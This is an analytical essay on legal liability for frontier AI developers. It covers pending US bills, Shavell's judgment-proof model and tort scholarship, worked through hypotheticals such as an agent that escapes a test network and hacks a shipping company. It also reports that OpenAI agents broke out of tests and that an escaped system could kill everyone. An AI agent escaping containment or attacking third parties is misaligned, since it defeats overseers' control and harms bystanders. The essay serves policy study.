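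Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, while "should have known" describes ordinary carelessness. A developer that never checks whether its new agent can break into networks could deny being reckless, because it was unaware of the danger. Under the test that 葉 reports, that ignorance would not excuse it if a reasonable developer would have checked. Stanciuc also describes a duty to set reasonable limits, so "should have known" is probably the right reading. A developer testing its own agent is also the operator, but the shipping company would sue it as the developer because that claim is easier to prove.

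The existing statute bars civil suits over the "negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware." Unless Congress repeals that sentence or writes an exception, developers will cite it against claims of negligent design.

The criminal penalties could help deter catastrophes whose damages exceed what a company can pay. Murphy said that executives could go to prison, 葉 reports. A company that can pay $200 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $200 billion of harm or $5 trillion, but the threat of prison does not depend on the company's ability to pay. However, prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and courts are reluctant to convict people for carelessness alone. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for making threats because the jury had needed to find only negligence. Congress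 can set a lower standard if it does so clearly, but even then prosecutors would probably charge only executives who had ignored warnings.

This bill would cover a cyberattack that shut down hospitals or a power grid, which is one of the three main routes to an AI catastrophe. It would not cover the epidemic, which involves no hacking. Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help even with cyberattacks, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

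### Ohm's testimony and the CLAIM Act

On September 30, the day before the senators announced their bill, Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's agents. According to Johnson, Ohm said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

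The comparison works even better in civil law. An employer generally pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them. Under the same rule, a developer would pay whenever its AI agent did something that would be wrongful if a person did it. That plainly covers breaking into a shipping company, but it is much less clear that it covers answering a stranger's biology questions.

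Ohm told the senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases against developers. He expected intent to be a problem in some criminal cases, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call. He also said that current law does not require AI companies to report when an attacker hacks or exploits their frontier models, according to 葉. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. Reporting matters for deterrence because a company cannot sue under any liability standard if it cannot find out whose agent broke into its systems.

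Of the proposals in Congress, Trahan's draft is the closest to what Ohm asked for. Reasonable care would be no defense, so the shipping company would not have to show how the developer had isolated its test network or what a better network would have looked like. If the agent had escaped despite every reasonable precaution, the shipping company would recover $300 million under the CLAIM Act but nothing under the Hawley-Murphy bill.

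This would affect how many risky tests a developer runs as well as how carefully it runs them. If one test in a thousand ended in such an escape, each test would carry $300,000 in expected damages. The developer would run only the tests worth more to it than that, and it might drop some meant to find dangerous skills.

The epidemic is a harder case because the draft is about agents. A model that answers a terrorist's questions in a chat window is not acting as an agent in the usual sense. If the model also ordered the genetic material and arranged for an outside laboratory to assemble it, the victims would have a stronger claim. Coverage would then depend on how the terrorist used the model, even though the expert advice might have been the most dangerous part. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the draft more broadly, as helping people harmed by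 "emerging artificial intelligence systems", so the definition of an agent could decide the case.

Law360 reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework on "catastrophic" AI risks the same day Trahan released her draft. Senator Blackburn's draft also treats catastrophic risks separately.

### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act combines liability with regulation. The November outline focuses on safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that a discussion draft, which existed by early December, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions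 against third parties.

The lack of intent, which protects the developer under hacking law, would be part of the victim's claim here. The shipping company's case fits well, because the agent did something nobody wanted and did it to a stranger. Transformer does not report whether the developer could avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care, but the developer in the test case ran its test badly and would be liable either way.

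In the epidemic, the model did what its user asked, so the developer would argue that the action was not unintended and that the terrorist, not the model, acted against third parties. The victims would reply that the developer's intentions matter, not the user's, and that the developer never meant its model to help anyone make a virus. Congress could settle the point by adding "including assistance with a crime" to the provision.

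The regulatory parts of the bill might help those victims more than the liability provision. In many states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that type of harm. A developer that skipped a required safety measure would have trouble defending against an ordinary state lawsuit, or against a claim under the AI LEAD Act if that bill also passed. The developer would also owe civil penalties for the violation even if no disaster followed.

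Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, according to Transformer, so a bill signed in mid-2027 would not be fully in force before the end of 2028. Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, which means a state could adopt something like the ARCH Act in the meantime.

### Strict liability for catastrophes alone

The ARCH Act declares developing, training and releasing frontier models to be abnormally dangerous, the category that courts use for blasting. It applies to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and developers could not use as a defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life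 Institute's summary of the bill, argues that victims cannot prove what went wrong when only the developer has access to the evidence.

Harm counts as catastrophic if it results in at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset vital to the state's security, economy, health or safety.

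Deaths and injuries can count toward the threshold from a single event or from all of one developer's models over twelve months, and property damage is also totaled over twelve months. California's SB 53 covers only single incidents. Oddly, under the yearly count, families could sue without proving a defect if a developer's chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year, but would have to rely on other law if the chatbots caused 99.

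The shipping company's $300 million loss falls below the threshold, and canceled business is not property damage in any case. The company's best argument would be that the attack disrupted critical infrastructure. In 2017, the NotPetya malware cost the shipping line Maersk up to $300 million and halted port terminals in several countries. A state court might well call that significant disruption, but a break-in that only delayed some parcels would not qualify. In that case, the developer would owe nothing under the Act, even if the same escaped agent could just as easily have shut down a port.

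The company could also argue that the legislature has put frontier development in the same category as blasting, so that ordinary strict liability applies even to smaller losses. The section that declares frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law" contains no threshold, and a later section preserves all common-law claims. The Future of Life Institute evidently did not intend this result, since its summary limits the "abnormally dangerous" label to cases of catastrophic harm. If a court accepted the argument, the company could probably recover for damaged equipment but not for canceled business, because strict liability for dangerous activities traditionally covers physical harm.

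The Act implicitly covers internal deployment, because liability attaches to "development" and "training" as well as release, and does not require a sale. If an unreleased agent escaped and killed 100 people, its developer would be strictly liable, provided that the harm had some connection to the state.

The epidemic victims' harm would far exceed the threshold, and they would not need to identify a safer design, but they would still have to prove causation. The developer could again argue that the terrorist would have found the same help elsewhere, and could still blame the deaths on his crime. There is some precedent against the second argument in a 1978 Alaska Supreme Court decision, which held companies strictly liable for an explosion at an explosives storage site near Anchorage even though thieves had set it off on purpose. Courts in other states would be free to disagree.

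### Released weights, exemptions and contracts

A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. For five years after release, the ARCH Act makes the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights or from any model derived from them.

Since the developer cannot fix copies that others hold, this rule can only affect what the developer does before release. The developer would have to consider what people might do with the model over the next five years, including after removing its safeguards. Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, victims would have to show that the model was already defective when the developer distributed it. But the five-year rule may also narrow the developer's liability. The general rule for frontier models in the same Act has no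 time limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. A developer that had published its weights would argue that the specific rule replaces the general one, and if it won, it would be free of liability under that Act after five years, however dangerous the model remained. The five-year rule also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the Act never properly defines, so the parties could also dispute which models the rule covers.

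The ARCH Act would hold only frontier developers liable. It would exempt businesses that use or resell a model, cloud companies, toolmakers, universities and ordinary users, although other laws would still apply to them. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. This helps the victim when a weaker company has built on the work of a richer one. More commonly, a business such as a bank or an airline has built its service on a small developer's model. The ARCH Act would give that business no reason to ask about the developer's finances, whereas the AI LEAD Act would.

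The Act also voids any contract provision that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a developer. This rule is clearly meant to preserve developers' incentive to prevent disasters, which would weaken if they could make their customers pay for a disaster. The customers could do little about a model that they had not trained.

Read literally, the ARCH Act's ban would also apply to liability insurance, because an insurer promises to defend and indemnify its customer. The Act has no exception for insurance, though a court would probably infer one, because the institute's summary presents the ban as protecting smaller businesses "from predatory contracts". If a court applied the words as written, developers could not insure their liability under the Act, and victims could collect only from the developers' own assets. Adding one sentence to the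 Act would fix the problem. The Future of Life Institute's product bill avoids it by voiding only promises from companies that helped make, distribute or deploy the model.

### The product liability alternative

The institute's product bill sets no minimum level of harm, so it would cover a single death if the model was dangerous in the ways the bill describes. It would end any dispute over whether software is a product, and it would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. The developer would have to prove the alteration. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) would not count as a substantial alteration, nor would any change the developer should have known that releasing the model would enable.

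Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal, a plaintiff would still need to prove a defect under existing state law, but a court should examine a list of specific factors. These include whether a person could understand and stop the model in time, and whether the developer secured the model's weights and tested for skills that could cause mass harm. The court should also consider whether the developer built filters that resisted foreseeable tricks and had independent people try to break them. Meeting the industry's current standard would not be a complete defense. Developers could learn from the list which precautions a court will examine, whereas under the ARCH Act they must work out for themselves how to avoid a disaster.

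The provision on records may be the most useful. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after deployment or release. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could presume against it on any factor to which the missing records were relevant. In the epidemic, this would help the victims show whether the developer had known that its model could assist with viruses and what it had done about it, but not whether the terrorist could have caused the epidemic without the model.

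The bill would help the shipping company less than it appears to. It leaves existing product law in place, which in most states applies to products that a company sells or distributes and rarely compensates a stranger for lost business alone. The bill's definition of a deployer includes someone who uses a model for their own purposes, so the shipping company could argue that internal use counts. But the bill does not state that a product can be defective before it reaches the market. The bill would also have courts check whether developers tested their controls under realistic conditions "rather than only in laboratory or sandbox settings" (a sandbox is a sealed-off computer environment). Realistic testing is sensible for a finished product, but it is more dangerous than sandbox testing when the agent being tested can hack.

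Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill would cover conduct that predates its enactment. It would apply to any harm that occurs 90 days or more after enactment, regardless of when the developer released the model. The criminal part of the Hawley-Murphy bill could not apply to earlier conduct in this way, because the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time.

### The money that remains out of reach

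None of the five proposals is known to require a developer to hold insurance, post a bond or keep a minimum amount of assets. The institute's two bills contain no such duty. The ARCH Act's findings state that no victim or downstream business could absorb or insure against these losses, but the Act does not address whether the developer could.

The institute's bills do not provide for punitive damages either, though they preserve other state claims, including any that allow such damages. The existing hacking statute offers private plaintiffs only compensation and court orders, so the Hawley-Murphy bill would need new language to offer more. The ARCH Act comes closest to a punitive award by letting a state attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm involves critical infrastructure. But the penalty would come after a catastrophe, when the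 developer might have no money left to pay it.

Strict liability improves the developer's incentive to take care because it makes victims more likely to win. Suppose the $5 trillion epidemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $500 million a year. If the developer could pay at most $200 billion, and victims who had to prove a defect would win a quarter of the time, its expected damages would be $5 million a year. If strict liability raised the victims' chances to three-quarters, its expected damages would rise to $15 million. That would triple the developer's financial incentive to take care, but its expected damages would still be only 3% of the expected harm.

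## Economic models of a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes

Even when a law covers a disaster and the victims can prove their case, a company cannot lose more than it has. A company is judgment-proof when a court could award more than its assets and insurance can pay. Even a rich company is judgment-proof if the accident is large enough. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how liability affects such a company, and later economists have built on that model.

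Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability just like one that brings $30,000. He also considers an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is thinking of building a nuclear power plant. An accident there could cost billions, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it should not, and then spend too little on making it safe.

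### What a precaution is worth

Let *L* be the loss from a disaster, *W* the assets of the company that might cause it, *p* the yearly chance of the disaster without a certain precaution, and *q* the lower chance with it. The precaution saves society *(p − q)L* a year in expected losses. A strictly liable company that could pay in full would save the same amount in expected damages. If *L* is more than *W*, the company saves only *(p − q)W*, because *W* is all it can lose.

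Suppose a developer has $500 billion, and its model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion epidemic. A better filter on dangerous biology questions would cut that chance to 0.05%.

| | Formula | Most the filter is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Society | *(p − q)L* | $2.5 billion |
| Developer under strict liability | *(p − q)W* | $0.25 billion |
| Developer under negligence | *pW* | $0.5 billion |

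Under strict liability, the developer has a tenth of the incentive it should have, because its assets are a tenth of the loss. That fraction, *W/L*, does not depend on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows, but the dollar amounts do. If the chance were 1% without the filter and 0.5% with it, every amount in the table would be ten times larger. The model therefore shows that a limit on what a company can pay weakens its incentive, and weakens it more as the possible loss grows. It does not show how much a real developer would spend on filters.

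### Why negligence can deter more

Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages, so installing the filter saves it all of its expected damages, *pW*, not just the half due to the lower risk.

Suppose the filter costs $0.4 billion a year. Under strict liability, a developer that buys it also expects to pay $0.25 billion in damages, for a total of $0.65 billion. Skipping the filter costs $0.5 billion in expected damages, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, a developer that buys the filter owes no damages, so it buys the filter because $0.4 billion is less than $0.5 billion. If the filter costs $1 billion, the developer skips it under either rule, even though the filter's benefit to society would still exceed its price.

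Shavell proved that, in general, a company starts to take the right amount of care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. In this example, a developer would buy every version of the filter worth having once its assets reached $2.5 trillion under negligence, but only at $5 trillion under strict liability.

This complicates the comparison of the bills in Congress. The CLAIM Act draft would impose strict liability, while the Hawley-Murphy bill is closer to negligence. The CLAIM Act gives a large developer at least as much reason as the Hawley-Murphy bill to guard against a $300 million break-in, but the Hawley-Murphy bill could be the stronger deterrent for a $5 trillion cyberattack.

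The advantage of negligence over strict liability depends on whether a court can identify the missing precaution. If victims could prove only half the time that a careless developer should have had the filter, skipping it would cost the developer $0.25 billion under negligence, the same amount the filter would save it under strict liability. Victims may not always win under strict liability either, because they must still prove causation. For a precaution that halves the risk, negligence deters more only if victims' chance of beating a careless developer is more than half their chance under strict liability. If those chances were a quarter and three-quarters, the filter would save the developer $0.125 billion under negligence and about $0.19 billion under strict liability.

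Courts can also make developers less safe by requiring too much care. Suppose a monitoring team would cost $0.3 billion a year and halve the risk that remained after the filter. That reduction is worth $1.25 billion to society, so a court has good reason to count the team as part of reasonable care. But the developer would then have to spend $0.7 billion on both measures to avoid $0.5 billion in expected damages, so it would adopt neither. It would have installed the filter if the court had required only that.

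Neither rule gives the developer enough reason to withdraw the model. Suppose the model earns $1 billion a year and is worth the same amount to society. It should not be released, because its expected harm is $2.5 billion a year even with the filter. A strictly liable developer would still release it without the filter, expect to pay $0.5 billion in damages and keep the other $0.5 billion. Under negligence, the developer would buy the filter, release the model and keep $0.6 billion.

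### When the disaster already exceeds the company's assets

In Shavell's model, the company can change the probability of a loss but not its size. But some precautions would make a disaster smaller, and liability gives a company no financial reason to take them if the smaller loss would still exceed its assets. Suppose an early-warning system would cut the cost of the epidemic from $5 trillion to $1 trillion. If the epidemic has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the system is worth $4 billion a year to society but nothing to a strictly liable developer with $500 billion, which would lose everything either way.

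Under negligence, the developer also gains nothing from the smaller loss. If it was careless, it loses its $500 billion in both cases, and if it was careful, it owes nothing. It would install the system only if it expected a court to treat the system as part of reasonable care.

The limit on what a developer can pay can even make it prefer the more dangerous of two plans. Suppose one way of releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of a $500 billion disaster, and another carries a 0.05% chance of a $5 trillion disaster. The second plan is five times worse for society, with an expected loss of $2.5 billion instead of $0.5 billion. But if either disaster would exceed what the developer can pay, it would choose the second plan under strict liability, because that plan halves the damages it expects to pay.

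### Safety spending by a company near bankruptcy

Shavell treated care as effort, such as a driver's attention, that does not reduce the money available for damages. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, assumed that care costs money and found that a company facing bankruptcy may take either too much care or too little.

If a small chemical company has a 40% chance of an accident that would bankrupt it, each dollar it spends on safety costs its owners only 60 cents on average, because there is a 40% chance that victims would have taken that dollar anyway. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) expresses this as a formula. A company with wealth *W* that spends *x* on care can lose at most *W − x* in an accident, which happens with probability *p(x)*. It therefore minimizes *x + p(x)(W − x)*, and each extra dollar of care costs it *1 − p*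 dollars.

The discount on safety spending almost disappears when a disaster is unlikely. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, a dollar spent on safety costs the developer 99.9 cents. If the biology filter costs $400 million, Beard's effect adds about $200,000 to the $250 million the filter is otherwise worth to the developer.

Economists disagree about whether strict liability or negligence works better once care costs money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that strict liability then produces more care. Miceli and Segerson found that negligence leads to the right amount of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does, as in Shavell's model. The filter figures support Miceli and Segerson, since $200,000 is far too little to close the $250 million gap between the two rules. Beard's result matters more for a company that expects an accident soon.

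### How much a developer has to lose

The example did not specify what made up the developer's $500 billion. Victims can collect the company's cash, buildings and chips, plus whatever a buyer would pay for the rest of the business. The owners lose more than that if the company fails, because they also lose its future profits. Deterrence depends on what the owners expect to lose, so a company's market value is a better guide to *W* than its bank balance, even though victims might collect much less than the market value.

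Developers differ greatly by this measure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reported that investors valued the French developer Mistral at about $6 billion in 2025 and OpenAI at $300 billion, while Alphabet and Microsoft were worth trillions. Valuations have risen quickly since then. Anthropic announced a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, and OpenAI announced one of $852 billion in March. The table uses round numbers to show what the filter would be worth to companies of different sizes.

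| Value at stake | Worth of the filter under strict liability | Worth of the filter under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $3 million | $6 million |
| $500 billion | $250 million | $500 million |
| $3 trillion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |

Under negligence, a $3 trillion company would be willing to pay more for the filter than the $2.5 billion it is worth to society, although a sensible court would not require it to. If negligence works as it should, the largest companies could therefore have enough incentive to prevent even a $5 trillion epidemic, while a small developer with an equally dangerous model would have almost no incentive.

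Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether developers could survive a $20 billion liability. He found that the largest technology companies clearly could, while many startups might go bankrupt. He concluded that inability to pay was not the main reason developers would take too little care. That conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, but it does not apply to a $5 trillion one.

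A company's market value can also overstate how much liability adds to its incentive to prevent a disaster. After a huge disaster, customers might leave and the government might close the company's data centers, whatever the courts did. If that destroyed $400 billion of a $500 billion company, lawsuits could take only the remaining $100 billion. The filter would still be worth $250 million to the developer, but liability would account for only $50 million of that. A new liability bill would add whatever part of the $50 million existing law didn't already provide.

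A company's structure can reduce the amount further. Shareholders can normally lose only the value of their shares. A parent company is a shareholder too, so its subsidiary's victims normally cannot collect from it. If a $3 trillion company moved its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with $5 billion, and courts respected the separation, the filter would be worth only $2.5 million to the group under strict liability. Courts sometimes ignore the separation (called "piercing the corporate veil"), but a plaintiff cannot count on it. Borrowing has a similar effect when a developer pledges its data centers to lenders, because those lenders collect from the data centers before accident victims do.

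Shavell suggested increasing what is at stake by extending liability to parties that have assets of their own and some control over the company that causes the harm. The AI LEAD Act would extend liability to deployers when a developer is insolvent. Shavell also listed safety regulation and criminal penalties, which can work even when a company cannot pay the damages.

Expecting a government rescue has the opposite effect. Trout notes that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail. If managers believed the federal government would save their company after a disaster, they would treat *W* as smaller than it is.

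### Managers and unlikely events

In Shavell's model, the company knows the probabilities and weighs them correctly. Real people tend to treat a very small chance as zero or else exaggerate it greatly, according to research that Trout reviews. Exaggeration could make managers more careful than the model predicts. Trout expects managers to ignore small chances more often than they exaggerate them, particularly in a young industry that is run by optimistic founders and has never had a major disaster.

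Managers also leave, and with a 0.1% chance of disaster each year, an executive who stays for five years has about a 99.5% chance of leaving before one happens. Skipping the filter would improve the company's results in each of those years. Successors would face the same choice, and each would probably be right to expect no disaster during their own term.

The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout describes, modeled companies that could go bankrupt from either an accident or poor profits. Companies could take more care than was best for society when accidents were the main threat to their survival, but they took less care than Shavell's model predicts when the main threat was poor profits. A startup that must impress investors within 18 months is closer to the second case.

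### Competition between developers

Some precautions delay a product's release, and a developer can lose business to competitors during the delay. Suppose a developer could halve the year's risk of the $5 trillion epidemic by testing for three more months, but would lose $2 billion of business. If $1.8 billion of that business went to equally good and much safer rivals, the delay would cost society only $0.2 billion. A developer that could pay for the whole epidemic would wait, because the delay would save it $2.5 billion in expected damages. A developer with only $500 billion would release on time under either rule.

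The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise counts lost market share among the costs of delaying a release for more testing. People seem to respond to this pressure even in a simplified setting. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants choosing between safe and unsafe development turned to the unsafe kind when they fell behind.

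For ordinary accidents, the market may correct some of the problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. The provider may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full benefit. Making it liable changes the results little, since it can recover some of the cost through higher fees. But the model covers mistakes such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, and expressly excludes catastrophes. The victims of an epidemic have no contract with the developer and cannot bargain for safer AI.

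Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race toward very powerful AI and argues that even an enormous danger may not slow it. In a simplified example, two developers compete for a $100 billion prize that goes to whichever deploys first, and deployment by either carries a danger with an expected cost of $200 billion to each of them. A developer that deploys first expects a net loss of $100 billion. If it waits, its rival deploys and it expects to lose $200 billion, so it deploys. Doubling the danger doesn't change this decision, because the developer then expects to lose $300 billion if it deploys first and $400 billion if it waits.

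Liability can change this choice because only the developer that deploys has to pay. In Tan's full model, liability removes the incentive to deploy too early once it equals the combined loss of both competitors. This works only if the developer can pay that sum, so Shavell's problem applies here too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful that danger will restrain companies. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading company gets ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both companies race when the risk is low enough, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and each would rather slow down to let safety research catch up.

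The two models differ mainly in how the other company behaves. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will deploy if the developer waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can see each other's progress and respond, so if one pauses, the other may pause too. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress, because one of them could build a large lead before the other noticed. This suggests that a law requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased AI models can do might make liability more effective.

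Fudenberg and Koh also note that restraint would be easier if companies bore some of society's losses as well as their own. Liability could make companies bear those losses, but it would have little effect in this model because a disaster already eliminates all of their future profits. It would have more effect on accidents that a company could survive.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything. In the model, three competing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power each puts into research, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result is an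 illustration and not an estimate of the real danger.

In Gan's model, developers go too fast because each wants the prize for finishing first and counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The prize accounts for most of the excess speed in his main example. A catastrophe in the model destroys everything the developers have at stake, so a court could take nothing more from them afterward, and they race anyway. If Gan is right about the size of the prize, a payment due before a catastrophe, or a limit on every developer at once, would do more to slow them than a larger damages award after it.

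### Disasters that leave no court

Shavell's formula assumes that a court can make the company pay after the disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, the company's expected damages are zero under either liability rule, whatever the value of *W*. A collapse of government could have nearly the same effect. Tan concludes that developers would have to put up money before deployment, because nobody would be left to pay or collect it later.

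A developer's managers could themselves die in a catastrophe, but that gives them a reason to be careful whether or not anyone can sue. They may also doubt that holding back would save anyone if a rival were about to take the same risk.

Liability could indirectly reduce the risk of extinction if the same precaution also prevented smaller disasters. Both Tan and Trout rely on this overlap. Suppose that a weakness in a developer's test network has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion cyberattack and a one in a million chance of letting a system escape and kill everyone. Better isolation would halve both risks. It would save a strictly liable developer with $500 billion an expected $50 million a year in damages from the cyberattack alone, and lowering the risk of extinction would require no extra spending. But research on controlling far more capable systems would not reduce the developer's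 expected liability if it prevented only the extinction.

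## Legal scholarship on proof, strict liability and what developers choose to learn

A liability bill changes a developer's incentives only where it goes beyond existing law, which for frontier developers is mainly state negligence law. Under that law, everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract or sale, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). Two years before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, they gave the example of a model that writes a computer worm during a test, after which the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. They thought existing law could plausibly make the developer pay.

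In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence covers internal deployment, stolen models and published weights, which product liability may not cover because nothing is sold. So the shipping company in the earlier test case, whose systems an unreleased agent wrecked, may already have a claim without a new statute. A bill could help the company and the victims of the epidemic overcome four obstacles.

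### Obstacles in a negligence case

People are liable in negligence only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, shows that this requirement can defeat a claim at three points: when the court decides whether the developer owed the victim a duty, whether it was careless, and whether its carelessness was closely enough connected to the harm. The outcome depends largely on how the court describes the harm. The shipping company would say it was obvious that an agent with hacking skills might escape and damage someone's computers. The developer would say that nobody could have predicted that this agent would combine these particular software flaws in this order.

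Abungu wants courts to use the general description when deciding whether there was a duty. He argues that developers chose to build systems they cannot fully explain or predict because such systems perform better, and that they should not escape liability because of that choice. His proposal covers only personal injury, so it would help the epidemic's victims but not the shipping company.

The defense may be weaker in practice. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer sued over its model's dangerous behavior had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented that behavior; the developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. But most of these suits concern chatbots and self-harm, which is now a familiar danger. After the first disaster of a new type, a developer would have more reason to argue that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, although the developer's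 own published warnings would count against that argument.

In the epidemic, the developer would also blame the terrorist. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse a defendant for someone else's crime only if the crime was unforeseeable. But a judge can rule on policy grounds that the defendant owed no duty, which ends the case before a jury considers foreseeability. Courts in different states have disagreed about whether to protect gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings. Judges have also sometimes limited liability because the harm was so large that full liability seemed unfair. If they did the same for AI, developers would have the least reason to prevent the largest disasters.

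The rule against recovery for purely economic loss creates what Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole". If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer usually has no negligence claim against the developer, because the only loss is money. If the court treats the shipping company's wrecked systems as damaged property, the company could claim for repairs and probably for the business it lost as a result. But a factory that stood idle because its parts never arrived would get nothing.

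Ramakrishnan suggests that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The Hawley-Murphy bill would do something similar for hacking, without waiting for the courts of fifty states.

Finally, the victims must show what the developer should have done differently. They can sometimes do this even if the whole industry is careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court found it careless to run a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugboats had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. The paper argues that courts could use voluntary standards in the same way. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, recommends a plan for halting work on an AI system that poses unacceptable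 risks, and many developers did not appear to have one. Victims would still have to prove that such a plan would have prevented their injuries.

Radios, however, already existed in 1932. Weil pointed out in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) that nobody knows how to build a highly reliable frontier model. If nobody had thought of a better precaution before the disaster, victims would find it extremely hard to prove that the developer's precautions were inadequate.

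### Frontier development as an abnormally dangerous activity

Weil would therefore treat frontier development like blasting. He relies on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law that judges often follow. The Restatement applies strict liability to an activity that is not in common use and that creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Very few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so he thinks the activity is clearly uncommon. He also thinks the risk is hard to deny if a model could plausibly cause more than $500 million of damage and nobody knows how to make it safe.

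Under this rule, a court would have to decide whether the model caused the harm, but not what a careful developer would have done. Developers would have a reason to invent new precautions, since even a precaution that no court would have required could save them from paying damages. They would also have to consider the remaining risk when deciding whether to build or release a model at all, or to wait. This is why strict liability, unlike negligence, led the booking company to withdraw its agent.

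In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that negligence law "has no purchase" on dangers that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot point to a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If a developer told a jury that it could not stop its model from behaving dangerously, the jury would probably ask why it had released the model, and might add punitive damages.

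Ramakrishnan is probably right about a developer that knows its model is very dangerous, but Weil's argument is stronger when the developer had only modest doubts about safety. The Pennsylvania court was describing a drug that nobody should take, whereas a frontier model is useful to millions of people. A jury would have to weigh that usefulness against a small and disputed chance of mass death before it could call the release careless. Under strict liability, the developer does that weighing instead of the jury.

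Courts may not accept Weil's theory without legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and courts usually decline to hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable after selling it. Courts have reasoned that the danger of a gun comes from its misuse, not its sale. A developer could make the same argument about a model that helped a terrorist, but not about an agent that escaped from the developer's own test, because nobody misused that agent. The doctrine therefore suits internal deployment better than public release, while the product liability bills are better suited to public release.

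Ramakrishnan adds that frontier development will become harder to call uncommon as more companies, including foreign ones, learn to build dangerous models. Whether a court considers it uncommon may depend on how the court defines the activity, since many people use these models but few companies train them. A legislature could settle the matter by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous, as the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would.

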